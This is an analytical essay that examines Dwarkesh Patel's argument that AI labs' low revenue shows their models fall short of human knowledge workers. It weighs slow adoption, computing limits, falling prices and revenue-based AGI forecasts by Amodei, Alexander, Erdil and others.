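# Revenue as a test of AI capability claims: Dwarkesh Patel's argument

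## What Patel argued in 2025

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel set out a test that uses AI companies' revenue to judge how capable their models are. He argued that if a model could do the work of an accountant or an editor, firms would pay for it on roughly the scale that they pay accountants and editors, and the companies selling such models would take in trillions of dollars a year. In 2025 they took in a tiny fraction of that. Patel hosts the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, a long-form interview show about AI, science and history. He is not an AI researcher, but he has interviewed many of the people who run and staff the leading AI companies.

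In both of his 2025 essays, Patel argued that firms buy little AI because it lacks ability, not because of adoption lag. Adoption lag, or diffusion lag, is the time between a technology becoming able to do a job and firms using it for that job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but Patel's December essay defines it as AI that can completely automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Knowledge work here means paid work that people do mainly by thinking, writing and using a computer, such as law, accounting, software and editing. Continual learning means getting better at a job by doing it and keeping what one has learned, as a human employee does. A lab is a company that trains the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

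### The view from one podcast's back office

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay of 2 June 2025, Patel (2025) disputed a claim he had often heard, that existing models would change the economy more than the internet did even if all AI progress stopped. He argued that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had not rebuilt their work around AI because it was hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. He did not think stodgy management was the reason.

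Patel's evidence came from his own work building small LLM tools for his podcast, on which he had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours. He asked models to rewrite automatic transcripts so that they read well, to pick out clips worth posting, and to write essays with him passage by passage. He rated the models 5 out of 10, although these are short, self-contained, text-in, text-out tasks, which a language model ought to do best.

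Patel was bothered less by the score than by the fact that it never rose. A model did improve within a session. If he threw out a bad paragraph and showed it his own version, its next suggestions could be good, but by the end of the session it had lost this improvement. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, works around the problem by condensing a long session into a written summary. Patel found that it would then undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it. He compared this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at her first mistake and writes careful notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker cold. Patel's point was that nobody could learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

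This is thin evidence about the Fortune 500, since it comes from one small media business and Patel names no large firm that tried the models and gave up. But he does offer a mechanism that would apply well beyond podcasting: a worker who never improves after the first morning is worth much less than a test of that morning's work would suggest. He therefore disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had told him that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled. Patel replied that, if progress stalled, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Claude 4 Opus could already rewrite his transcripts to some extent, but he still paid a human to do it.

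He then gave two forecasts, each of which he would bet on at even odds. By 2028, AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and filing the form. By 2032, AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar job. For example, after six months, an AI video editor would know his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, commented under Patel's essay that he had about the same date for the taxes. His only serious disagreement was about learning on the job, which he gave even odds of arriving by the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up AI research first.

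### The argument in steps

Six months later Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, moved from his own office to the world economy. Knowledge workers, he noted, earn tens of trillions of dollars a year between them. Set out in steps, his argument is this:

1. If AI models were as capable as human knowledge workers, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on them.
2. Firms spend nothing like that. What the labs earn is smaller by orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
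3. So AI models are not as capable as human knowledge workers.

The argument is a valid *modus tollens*: if A then B; not B; therefore not A. If both premises are true, the conclusion must be too. The second premise, that the models don't bring in trillions, can be checked against company accounts, so the argument depends on the first, that capable models would.

That claim assumes that firms would adopt capable AI quickly. Patel insists that they would, because an AI worker would be easier to bring in than a human one, and he calls the appeal to adoption lag "cope", a comforting excuse. The claim also assumes that the labs would have enough computing power to meet demand and would keep their prices up.

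Computing power was certainly short. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, reported that the company's revenue had tracked its available computing power, and argued that more of it would have brought in money faster. But a shortage does not explain much of the gap. If buyers were competing for a limited supply of something that could replace a salaried employee, its price would rise towards a salary, but Friar described intelligence delivered at "cents per million tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text in which labs meter use).

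Price is a harder problem for Patel's argument, because he predicts in the same essay that competition between labs will stay fierce, and competition pushes prices down towards costs. He does not discuss the possibility that, once computing power is plentiful, models could do trillions of dollars' worth of work while firms pay much less than that for it.

Patel also observes in the written essay that a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work comes from the very best people. Top AI researchers are worth billions to Mark Zuckerberg, while the least able add roughly nothing. He warns that anyone who compares a model with the median worker will therefore overestimate the value it can generate. The warning is sensible, but it means a model could equal the median lawyer or analyst and still fall well short of trillions in revenue. Low revenue would then show only that models had not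 reached the top of the range.

### Three orders of magnitude, not four

In the written essay Patel puts the gap between lab revenue and wages at "4 orders of magnitude", a factor of 10,000. The figures do not bear this out. Friar gives OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning the revenue of a short period scaled up to a full year, as $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that collects such data, had it at $13 billion by August 2025 and on course to pass $20 billion by the end of the year. Take $20 trillion as a low reading of "tens of trillions" in wages, and the sum is

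$20 trillion ÷ $20 billion = 1,000,

which is three orders of magnitude. Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Adding it brings the total to about $25 billion and the factor down to about 800. (The sum mixes an annualised figure with a full-year one, which hardly matters at this level of precision, and other labs' revenue would only narrow the gap.) To get a factor of 10,000 from the same wages one needs revenue of $2 billion, which is what OpenAI alone was making two years earlier.

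Patel may have noticed this. In a transcript of the essay's audio version, released on 23 December, he says labs are "orders of magnitude off this figure" without giving a number (Patel, 2025, *What are we scaling?*).

Patel's argument survives the correction, since a factor of 1,000 is still enormous. The figure he compares revenue against matters more than the error. His premise is that firms would spend trillions, but he measures the shortfall against the entire wage bill, which is tens of trillions. Spending of $2 trillion a year would satisfy the premise as he words it, and the labs were short of that by a factor of about 80 to 100. The gap was therefore closer to two orders of magnitude than four.

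The same figures are hard to reconcile with Patel's statement in June that existing models might eventually displace some white-collar jobs, though fewer than a quarter. If they displaced one job in a hundred, then with total wages of $20 trillion, the wages replaced would come to $200 billion a year, eight times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Unless AI sells for a small part of the wages it replaces, even that much displacement means the models of 2025 could do more than firms were yet paying for, so Patel's own view implies that some of the gap was due to slow adoption.

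### From "something is missing" to "continual learning is missing"

Patel also argues that the ability the models lack is continual learning. This claim is separate from the revenue test, and the revenue gap cannot establish it. At most, the gap shows that models lack something firms would pay for, which might equally be reliability over long tasks, skill at operating software, or the ability to notice their own mistakes.

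Patel's case for continual learning has to rest on other evidence, and in December he adds another example to the one about the saxophone. At a dinner, a biologist said her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for this task. Patel agrees that it would be easy, but thinks the researcher overlooked what makes the biologist worth employing. He argues that nobody is going to build one training pipeline for the way her lab prepares its slides and another for the next small task there, whereas she learns such things as she works, perhaps a hundred times a day.

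He also points out that labs pay a supply chain of companies to build practice environments, where models learn by trial and reward to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this effort would be wasted if models were about to learn on the job. Patel accepts that teaching a model common tools such as Excel once is cheaper than having every customer's copy learn them afresh, but he says most jobs depend on knowledge particular to one company.

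Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already disputed Patel's diagnosis in a comment under the June essay. He agreed with much of the essay, including a date of around 2032 for drastic change, but guessed that something else was the bottleneck for most useful tasks. In software engineering, he said, models working alone could not match a human given three hours, usually because they acted clumsily or got confused within a single session. He thought some fairly simple extra training would enable models to do the podcast chores, but that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy product. The revenue figures fit both explanations equally well.

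### Moving the goalposts

AI optimists often complain that sceptics move the goalposts by asking for something else once a model does what they said it never would. Patel concedes that the complaint is often fair, but he defends moving the goalposts. If someone had shown him Gemini 3, Google's late-2025 model, in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. General understanding, reasoning and the ability to learn a task from a few examples had each looked like the obstacle to AGI. Models acquired all three, but the jobs remained. Patel says it is reasonable to conclude that human labour involves more than he had realised.

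Much of this is right. Patel still defines the outcome as AI that can take over nearly all knowledge-work jobs, but he has changed the list of abilities he thought would be enough to produce it. He should revise that list if AI has every ability on it and still can't take over those jobs. The weak point is that he infers this failure from revenue. Since labs are not making trillions, he concludes that his old definition of AGI must have been too narrow. If slow adoption or low prices were keeping revenue down, he would keep adding abilities to a list that was already complete.

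Patel sums up the period by saying that models grow more impressive at the pace expected by people with short timelines (forecasts that put AGI a few years off), and more useful at the pace expected by people with long ones. "Impressive" refers to results on exams, benchmarks and demonstrations, and "useful" refers to what firms will pay for. This summary fits his experience with the transcripts but fits OpenAI's accounts less well, since revenue that triples every year is growing fast, even if it starts from almost nothing.

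Trillions of dollars in revenue would leave Patel without an argument, because his second premise would be false. Low revenue can never count against him, because whatever a new model does, he can infer from low revenue that another ability is missing, and he has said he will. He expects significant progress on continual learning by 2030, along with revenue in the hundreds of billions, and he foresees himself saying even then that the models "also need X, Y, and Z". This also protects his diagnosis that models lack continual learning, since if models learn on the job and still don't sell, he can say that continual learning was necessary but not sufficient.

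To refute Patel, a critic needs evidence of ability that does not depend on revenue. Models would have to hold whole jobs for months, to their employers' satisfaction, while similar firms declined to buy them. Patel proposed two tests of this kind in June 2025, the taxes and the video editor, and he has not changed the second. By November 2026 he expected AI to surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030. Yet that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) remarked that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". If models came to do that job and many like it, and revenue did not rise, he could not blame the shortfall on another missing ability.

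## Can slow adoption explain the low revenue?

Patel dismisses slow adoption as an explanation for the low revenue. He thinks firms would take on AI as capable as a person at least as fast as they hire people, rather than the way they adopt machines.

### Hiring as the comparison

Patel borrows the central comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes observed that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants join a new country's economy almost at once, and argued that AGI will be able to do the same. A commenter on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, a 2024 essay on the history of engines, explained that people who think of AI as a new technology will expect it to take decades to spread through the economy, while those who think of it as an educated newcomer who looks for openings and learns the job will expect weeks, months or at most years.

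Patel thinks an AI worker would have an easier start than the immigrant. It could read all of a firm's Slack messages and shared files in minutes and immediately acquire whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. The firm would also avoid the risk of recruiting, which Patel likens to a lemons market, where sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers don't. For example, used-car buyers who can't spot the "lemons", cars that keep breaking down, offer only an average price, so owners of good cars refuse to sell and the cars left on the market get worse. Employers have a similar problem, because candidates know more about their abilities than an interview reveals, and a bad hire is expensive. A firm that had found one good AI worker could start more copies of it.

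Patel argues that firms hire people all the time, even though hiring is troublesome, and that AI workers would be less trouble. He concludes that if firms aren't taking on AI workers, the AI can't do what people do.

This argument is about AGI, which Byrnes defines in *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) as AI that can found and run companies, do research and learn new skills by itself. He adds that it does not exist yet. Copies that share what they learn would have to learn on the job, which Patel says models can't do. Patel's inference is still valid, because it requires only that firms would quickly adopt such AI if it existed. But low revenue then rules out less than he suggests, because a model might match an average accountant at accounting and still be unable to work out for itself how a firm operates or pass on what it learned there. Firms might adopt a model like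 that no faster than other software.

### Obstacles that a new employee avoids

Patel's AI worker reads a firm's entire Slack and shared drive in its first minutes. No careful firm would give a new employee that much access, because those files include salaries, legal disputes and customers' data. Firms have a routine for giving a new accountant a login that opens the accounting folders. For an AI system, the security staff have to work out what it may read, what it may change and whether an outsider could trick it into leaking something, and until they do, its reading speed is of little use.

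Lawyers also have more to do on a contract with a lab than on a standard employment contract, because they have to consider where the firm's data will go and who pays if the AI makes an expensive mistake. An accountant who makes such a mistake can lose her job and perhaps her licence, and her employer's insurer has long experience of covering accountants.

Immigrants still face some of these obstacles. A foreign-trained doctor, for example, usually has to requalify before practising. In the discussion under *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, one reader doubted that the median immigrant integrates to any notable extent within months. He said that someone who lands a senior post at JP Morgan does, but that such people are a tiny elite, and he distinguished integration from picking up odd jobs. Byrnes specified highly skilled immigrants, so this doesn't refute him, but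 it suggests that the comparison works least well in licensed professions such as law and medicine.

Patel's comparison holds up much better on the redesign of work. According to the same essay, electric motors, invented in the late 1800s, took about fifty years to transform factories. Owners had to replace one big engine and its central shaft with a motor on every machine, and then rearrange the floor. Firms have to rearrange work around AI today largely because it does only part of a job. A worker who can do the whole job can take over from the previous one without that rearrangement.

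The owner of Gwern.net gave an example in that discussion. He had been asking artists about decorative initial letters for his pages, a project that might have taken thousands of dollars and months of correspondence. When image generators became good enough, he gave up on the artists the same night. He had no lawyers or security staff to consult and nothing to reorganise.

Copying a vetted model has a real advantage over recruiting people, but a smaller one than it seems. A firm doesn't have to vet each copy, but it still has to vet the model first, and may have to do so again when the lab replaces it. Every copy also has the same flaws, so a prudent firm would test a model more thoroughly than a single recruit.

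Once a firm has approved an AI system, though, it can start a thousand copies the next day, while hiring a thousandth person takes about as much work as hiring the first. We would therefore expect a wait, followed by growth much faster than hiring allows. The length of the wait is mostly an empirical question, and Patel debated it with someone who had sales figures.

### Amodei's two exponentials

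In February 2026, Patel put the "cope" argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in an interview published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei rejected both the view that AI will take forever to spread and the view that it will transform everything at once. He described one fast exponential in what models can do and another, following it, in their spread through the economy. For the second, he pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year.

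Amodei's main example was Claude Code. Developers can set it up easily and start at once, and he saw no reason why those at large companies should be slower to do so than those at start-ups. Yet individual enthusiasts and young start-ups adopt such products "many months faster" than, for example, a large enterprise that sells food. The large company's legal department has to approve the product, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and someone has to set it up for everyone. Executives who don't follow AI closely have to decide whether it is worth spending $50 million on. They then have to explain the decision to people two levels below them, who plan how 3,000 developers will start using the product. Even so, Amodei said, big companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, and some were bypassing parts of their purchasing rules to get it.

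This is better evidence than the immigrant comparison, because the product is the same in both cases and only the buyer differs. But a model may be more useful on a start-up's small, new program than on a large company's twenty-year-old one, in which case some of the delay reflects the model's ability. The delay Amodei describes is also only a matter of months, which would not explain a gap as large as Patel's for long.

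Patel accepted that there would be "a slight slowdown", but he objected to the claim that the capabilities are already there and only adoption is holding AI back. Amodei does not hold that view either. He told Patel that he didn't believe AI was basically at AGI. He uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" for AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use a computer as office workers do. If that existed, he said, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. His company would profit if people believed it already existed, which makes his admission more credible.

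They disagreed about what happens once such AI exists. Amodei had a hunch that it was one or two years away, but he was less sure when trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He thought that might take another one or two years, possibly five, although he doubted it would take that long. Later in the conversation he described a slower case in which the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030. He called that two-year delay the slow end of adoption, even though he had earlier allowed for five years.

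Patel had a good reply to the point about cautious companies. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies. They would avoid an existing bank's legal department but would still need a banking licence, and a new drug would still need clinical trials, as both men acknowledged.

### Why labs don't buy enough computing to find out

Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if trillions in revenue might be so close. Amodei answered that uncertainty about adoption, even of only a year or two, makes such a purchase ruinous.

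Building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so a lab must decide in 2026 how much computing it wants at the end of 2027. Anthropic began 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion. Another tenfold rise would bring that to $100 billion by December, and a second would bring it to $1 trillion a year later. A lab that trusted this curve would order $1 trillion of computing a year, starting then, and Amodei assumed that it would have to commit to five years, or $5 trillion in all. If revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach

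$10 billion × 5 × 5 = $250 billion,

and the lab would owe four times what it earned. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would not save a company that had bought on that scale. He therefore plans for hundreds of billions and accepts that he may be unable to serve all the demand. Anthropic's purchases, he said, would cover strong growth but not another full tenfold a year.

Such caution limits what a lab can sell. In a simplified example with invented numbers, Amodei supposed that a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing. Half serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, and the other half trains new models. At the same ratios, a lab that had ordered $300 billion of computing could sell $450 billion worth of AI. If customers wanted $1 trillion worth, the lab would have to turn some away, raise its prices, or take computing away from training the next model.

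Raising prices is the option that supports Patel's argument, because buyers who knew that the AI could replace an expert would bid up its price, and revenue could rise without new data centres. The limit on computing therefore matters most in the early years, when many buyers are still finding out what the AI is worth to them. Slow adoption and scarce computing reinforce each other in that period. Labs order less computing because they don't know how fast firms will buy, and when firms do want more, the new data centres are still a year or two away.

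This limit may be temporary. Amodei estimated that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026, and that the amount was tripling every year. That would make about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At his figure of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, spending would be $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion in 2029. On these rough numbers, the industry was preparing for about the revenue that Patel said capable AI would bring.

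### Forecasts of a longer delay

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects a longer wait than Amodei does. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he separately forecasts AGI and the replacement of workers. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, slightly below Patel's 95%. His "diffusion gap" is the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs.

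| Alexander's forecast, June 2026 | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Length of the diffusion gap | under 3 years | under 10 years | none given |

He gives no 75% figure for the gap because he thinks other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. In the scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI does more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s.

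Alexander starts with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster than the PC did, so he halves that gap to about ten years. AGI could shorten it further by handling its own adoption. A company that bought computers needed an IT department and security experts, but AGI could do those jobs and train the staff too. Regulation could lengthen the gap, and it accounts for almost all the probability he puts on gaps of more than ten years. But he notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

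Alexander's gap measures jobs, but revenue could rise well before AI does half of them. Knowledge workers earn $20 trillion a year in total, so labs could earn $2 trillion by replacing a tenth of that work at the wages people earn now, or a fifth at half that price. A ten-year gap might therefore include only a few years of misleadingly low revenue.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025). In his slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote that AI's transformative effects would come "over decades". Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, early users learn to work with it, and finally organisations, laws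 and customs adapt. More capable models do little to speed up the last stage. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

They also warn against confusing access with use. Narayanan compared a survey finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI with an estimate that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That shows shallow use, but Patel would say it is shallow because the models aren't good enough. The evidence from radiology is just as ambiguous. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan knew of no particular ability in which radiologists beat AI that would explain this, and suggested that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.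 Patel could agree and add that AI can't do the rest of the job.

One of their examples is harder for Patel to explain. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chose the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Most people had not selected a thinking model before then, even though it was on the menu and they didn't need a legal department's approval to use it.

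A reader of Patel's December essay made a similar point about programming. Claude is worth much less to a programmer through an ordinary chat window than through Claude Code, which Anthropic's engineers had to work hard to make as good as it is. The reader argued that if nobody had built such tools, Patel would wrongly conclude that the best models were useless for coding. Other kinds of work may need a similar product that nobody has built yet. Patel can answer that a human recruit needs no special product built around her. That is true, and it shows that the models fell short of a human recruit, but not that they were worth only what firms were paying for them.

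Narayanan and Kapoor also think that slow adoption limits what models can do. Narayanan argues that models have already learned what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, by Second Thoughts, summarizes Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay as saying that each advance in AI has to wait until the previous one is widely deployed. If they are right, models lack abilities because too few firms have used them, so Patel's choice between missing ability and slow adoption is partly a false one. Patel himself expects AI to improve mainly through experience at work once it can learn there.

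### How long low revenue can mislead

Whether slow adoption can explain the low revenue depends largely on when the capability is supposed to have arrived. It is a weak explanation if AI has been at human level for some time, but a serious reason to expect revenue to lag if the capability has only just appeared. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic needed to grow about eightyfold from its 2025 level to reach $2 trillion a year. Even at tenfold growth a year, that would take about two years, and at threefold, the rate at which OpenAI had been growing, it would take about four.

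So if models able to replace knowledge workers had appeared at the end of 2025, anyone judging by revenue might have kept denying it until between late 2027 and the end of 2029. These growth rates are only a rough guide. They partly reflect improvements in the models, so firms might adopt an unchanging model more slowly. But AI that could replace an employee might sell faster than anything labs have sold so far.

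Small firms should show whether AI can do whole jobs sooner than the world's total spending does, because they face few obstacles to adopting it. If it could, businesses with a handful of staff and no purchasing department would be replacing people long before large companies did. Patel's podcast is such a business. He still hired people to pick clips from transcripts, although he told Amodei in February 2026 that models now did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of it, up from the five out of ten he had given them for such chores the previous June.

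## What revenue figures say about capability and timelines

Slow adoption is only one of the things that can separate what AI models can do from what labs earn. Labs may also sell the work far below the wage it replaces, and other companies may take part of the money on its way to them. A formula keeps these apart:

R = W × c × a × p × k

R is a lab's yearly revenue, and W is the total that knowledge workers earn in a year. The share of their work that AI can do is c, and the fraction of that share that firms actually give to AI is a. The price of the AI's work, as a fraction of the wage, is p, and the fraction of that price that reaches the lab is k.

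Suppose bookkeepers earn $100 billion a year and AI can do half their work. Firms give it a fifth of that half and pay a quarter of the wage for it, and labs keep 80 cents of every dollar. Revenue is then

$100 billion × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = $2 billion.

Patel concludes that c must be tiny because R is tiny compared with W. In this example he would put c at 2%, when it is 50%. His inference works only if a, p and k are all close to 1.

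### The wage bill

Patel told Amodei that people earn "upwards of $50 trillion in wages". This figure is too large for W because it covers all workers, including cooks, nurses and builders, whose jobs a language model can't take over.

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, offers a better figure in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He started with jobs that people can do from home, which the economists Dingel and Neiman found to account for 46% of American wages. That came to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States makes up roughly a quarter of the world economy, so he multiplied by four to get $30 trillion, then cut this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs. The size of the cut is a guess, and jobs that people can do from home are not exactly the same as knowledge work, but the figure would have to be wrong by much more than a third to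 affect the argument.

### What $68 billion is compatible with

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Four such quarters would make $68 billion, so

R ÷ W = $68 billion ÷ $20 trillion = 0.34%.

If a, p and k are all 1, AI can do 0.34% of knowledge work. But revenue would be the same if AI could do 34% of knowledge work and firms gave it a tenth of that work at a tenth of the wage (0.34 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0034). It would also be about the same if AI could do 95% of knowledge work, which is roughly what Patel means by AGI, and a and p were each 6%.

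Patel would have good reason to reject the last case. If AI could do nearly everything for 6% of the wage, firms would not leave 94% of that work with people for long. A low price encourages adoption, so a and p are unlikely to both stay very small. They could both stay small for a while if the lab's fees were a minor part of a firm's cost of using AI, for example because staff had to check all its output. The 34% case is easier to believe, but it also requires firms to be slow to adopt a cheaper option.

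If a, p and k are all no greater than 1, c is at least R ÷ W. Revenue therefore sets a minimum on capability, but Patel's argument requires a maximum. Even the minimum is approximate, because some customers use AI for things they would never have paid a person to do. A student's subscription, for example, adds to R without replacing anyone's wages.

### Value capture and falling prices

Multiplying p by k gives value capture, the share of AI work's value that reaches the lab as revenue. The rest stays with customers or goes to other firms.

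Some of the money customers pay for AI models goes to the companies that sell them on the labs' behalf. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its share prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). If a customer paid $100 and the partner kept $20, one lab might report $100 and the other $80 for the same sale. This makes the two labs' revenues hard to compare, but the effect is too small to obscure a tenfold difference.

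Falling prices can. Epoch AI has found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance drops steeply every year.

Suppose a model can review routine contracts for a tenth of a lawyer's wage, and competition then cuts that price by 90% in a year, so p falls from 10% to 1%. The model can still do the work, so c hasn't changed, but the lab earns only a tenth as much for the same work.

Labs' average prices fall much more slowly than this, because customers keep moving to newer models. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, or about 5% of its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion. If all its prices had been falling tenfold a year and customers had bought the same amount, revenue would have dropped by more than 40% from one quarter to the next. So most of what labs earn probably comes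 from new abilities that few competitors can match, which makes revenue a poor guide to the abilities that models have had for a year or two.

Lower prices can also raise revenue, because customers buy more. The formula leaves this out, since W includes only work that people are paid to do now. For example, a firm might pay lawyers $10,000 per contract to read its 100 largest contracts, or $1 million in all. If AI reads a contract for $1,000, the firm may have it read all 5,000, for $5 million. The lab then earns five times the wages it replaced, and R ÷ W overstates what the AI can do. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, and its revenue still rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But it had also released better models and put more effort into agents, which carry out tasks for customers, so the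 price cuts may not explain the growth.

### Jobs with a few tasks left over

Firms can't hand many jobs over to AI one piece at a time, though the formula assumes they can. If AI can do 18 of an accountant's 20 tasks, but the last two need someone who knows the client and can sign the accounts, the firm still needs an accountant. It will pay for the time AI saves her while continuing to pay her salary.

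*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) discusses a model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which the tasks that still need people, which economists call weak links, hold back the gains from automating everything else. Jones and Tonetti estimated that output would be only 4% higher by 2040. The essay objects that companies would have strong reasons to aim new research at those tasks, and that AI might help people do them faster even where it couldn't automate them.

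Weak links support Patel's argument in one respect. He defines AGI by whole jobs, so if models can do most tasks but few whole jobs, he is right that they fall short of AGI. But revenue could then stay low while c, measured in tasks, rose to 80% or 90%, and jump when models learned the remaining tasks. Anyone using revenue to track progress would have little warning of that jump.

### Extrapolating revenue

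Several forecasters use revenue in the opposite direction. They don't argue from low revenue that models are weak today. They ask when revenue will be so high that models must be extremely capable. That is the safer inference, since labs could hardly collect trillions of dollars a year for work their models couldn't do. But it depends on revenue continuing to grow. If revenue multiplies by g every year, the number of years until it reaches a target is

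t = ln(target ÷ current) ÷ ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, started from about $20 billion at the end of 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. Its target was $100 trillion, which is close to the output of the whole world economy. The sum is ln(5,000) ÷ ln(4.1) = 6.0 years, or the end of 2031.

| Forecaster | Starting revenue | Yearly growth | Target | Date reached |
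|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $20 billion, leading labs | 4.1-fold | $100 trillion | around the end of 2031 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | $20 billion, AI companies | 3-fold | $2 trillion | late 2029 |
| Thomas Larsen | $10 billion, Anthropic | 10-fold | $100 billion to $10 trillion | end of 2026 to end of 2028 |
| Erdil | Nvidia's, early 2025 | its recent rate | $20 trillion | 2032 or 2033 |

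The revenue targets differ partly because the forecasters assume AI companies will keep different shares of the value their AI creates. Greenblatt and Erdil both want to know when AI could do all the work that people can do remotely, and both value that work at $20 trillion. Erdil looks for revenue equal to the full wage bill, while Greenblatt looks for only $2 trillion because he assumes that AI companies keep 10% of the value.

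Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defines AGI as the point at which removing the AIs from AI research would slow it more than removing the humans would. He thinks the leading lab will have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year at that point. The low end is well below Walmart's revenue of about $700 billion a year, but Walmart makes its money by selling existing goods, whereas a lab can reach that size only by finding a great deal of new work for its models.

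The AI Futures Project also says that it is unclear how much revenue would count as AGI. This uncertainty matters less when growth is fast. If the right target is ten times higher, the forecast date is later by one year at tenfold annual growth, 2.1 years at threefold growth, and 5.7 years at 50% growth. The forecasts therefore depend far more on whether growth lasts than on the choice of target.

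None of these forecasters is confident that growth will hold up. The AI Futures Project admits that the method is somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. It thinks AI might be an exception, since AI could in principle do everything, but it relies mainly on trends in what models can do. Greenblatt put the chance of growth holding up until $2 trillion at about 30%. Larsen called his own growth assumption dubious.

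One of Larsen's readers raised a deeper objection. If a lab can reach $10 trillion in revenue only by building AGI, then anyone who predicts that it will get there has already assumed AGI. The reader compared the lab to a puppy that has doubled in size in a few weeks. The puppy would become a giant if it kept growing at that rate, but its recent growth is no evidence that it is a mutant. The comparison understates the case for continued AI growth, because we know why puppies stop growing and have no equally good reason to expect AI to stop at any particular size. But the reader is right that we can't tell from the revenue curve whether the next ability will arrive, and we need evidence about the technology to predict that.

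### Erdil's case for a slowdown

Erdil takes the slowdown most seriously. He chose Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells to many kinds of AI company. If its growth rate held, its revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown in a nearly straight line, by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries, which Erdil considers far too pessimistic.

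He settles on an assumption in between, that the growth rate drops by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He points to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Since 2000, it has doubled at most twice after inflation. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he put the chance of it happening within ten years at around 30%.

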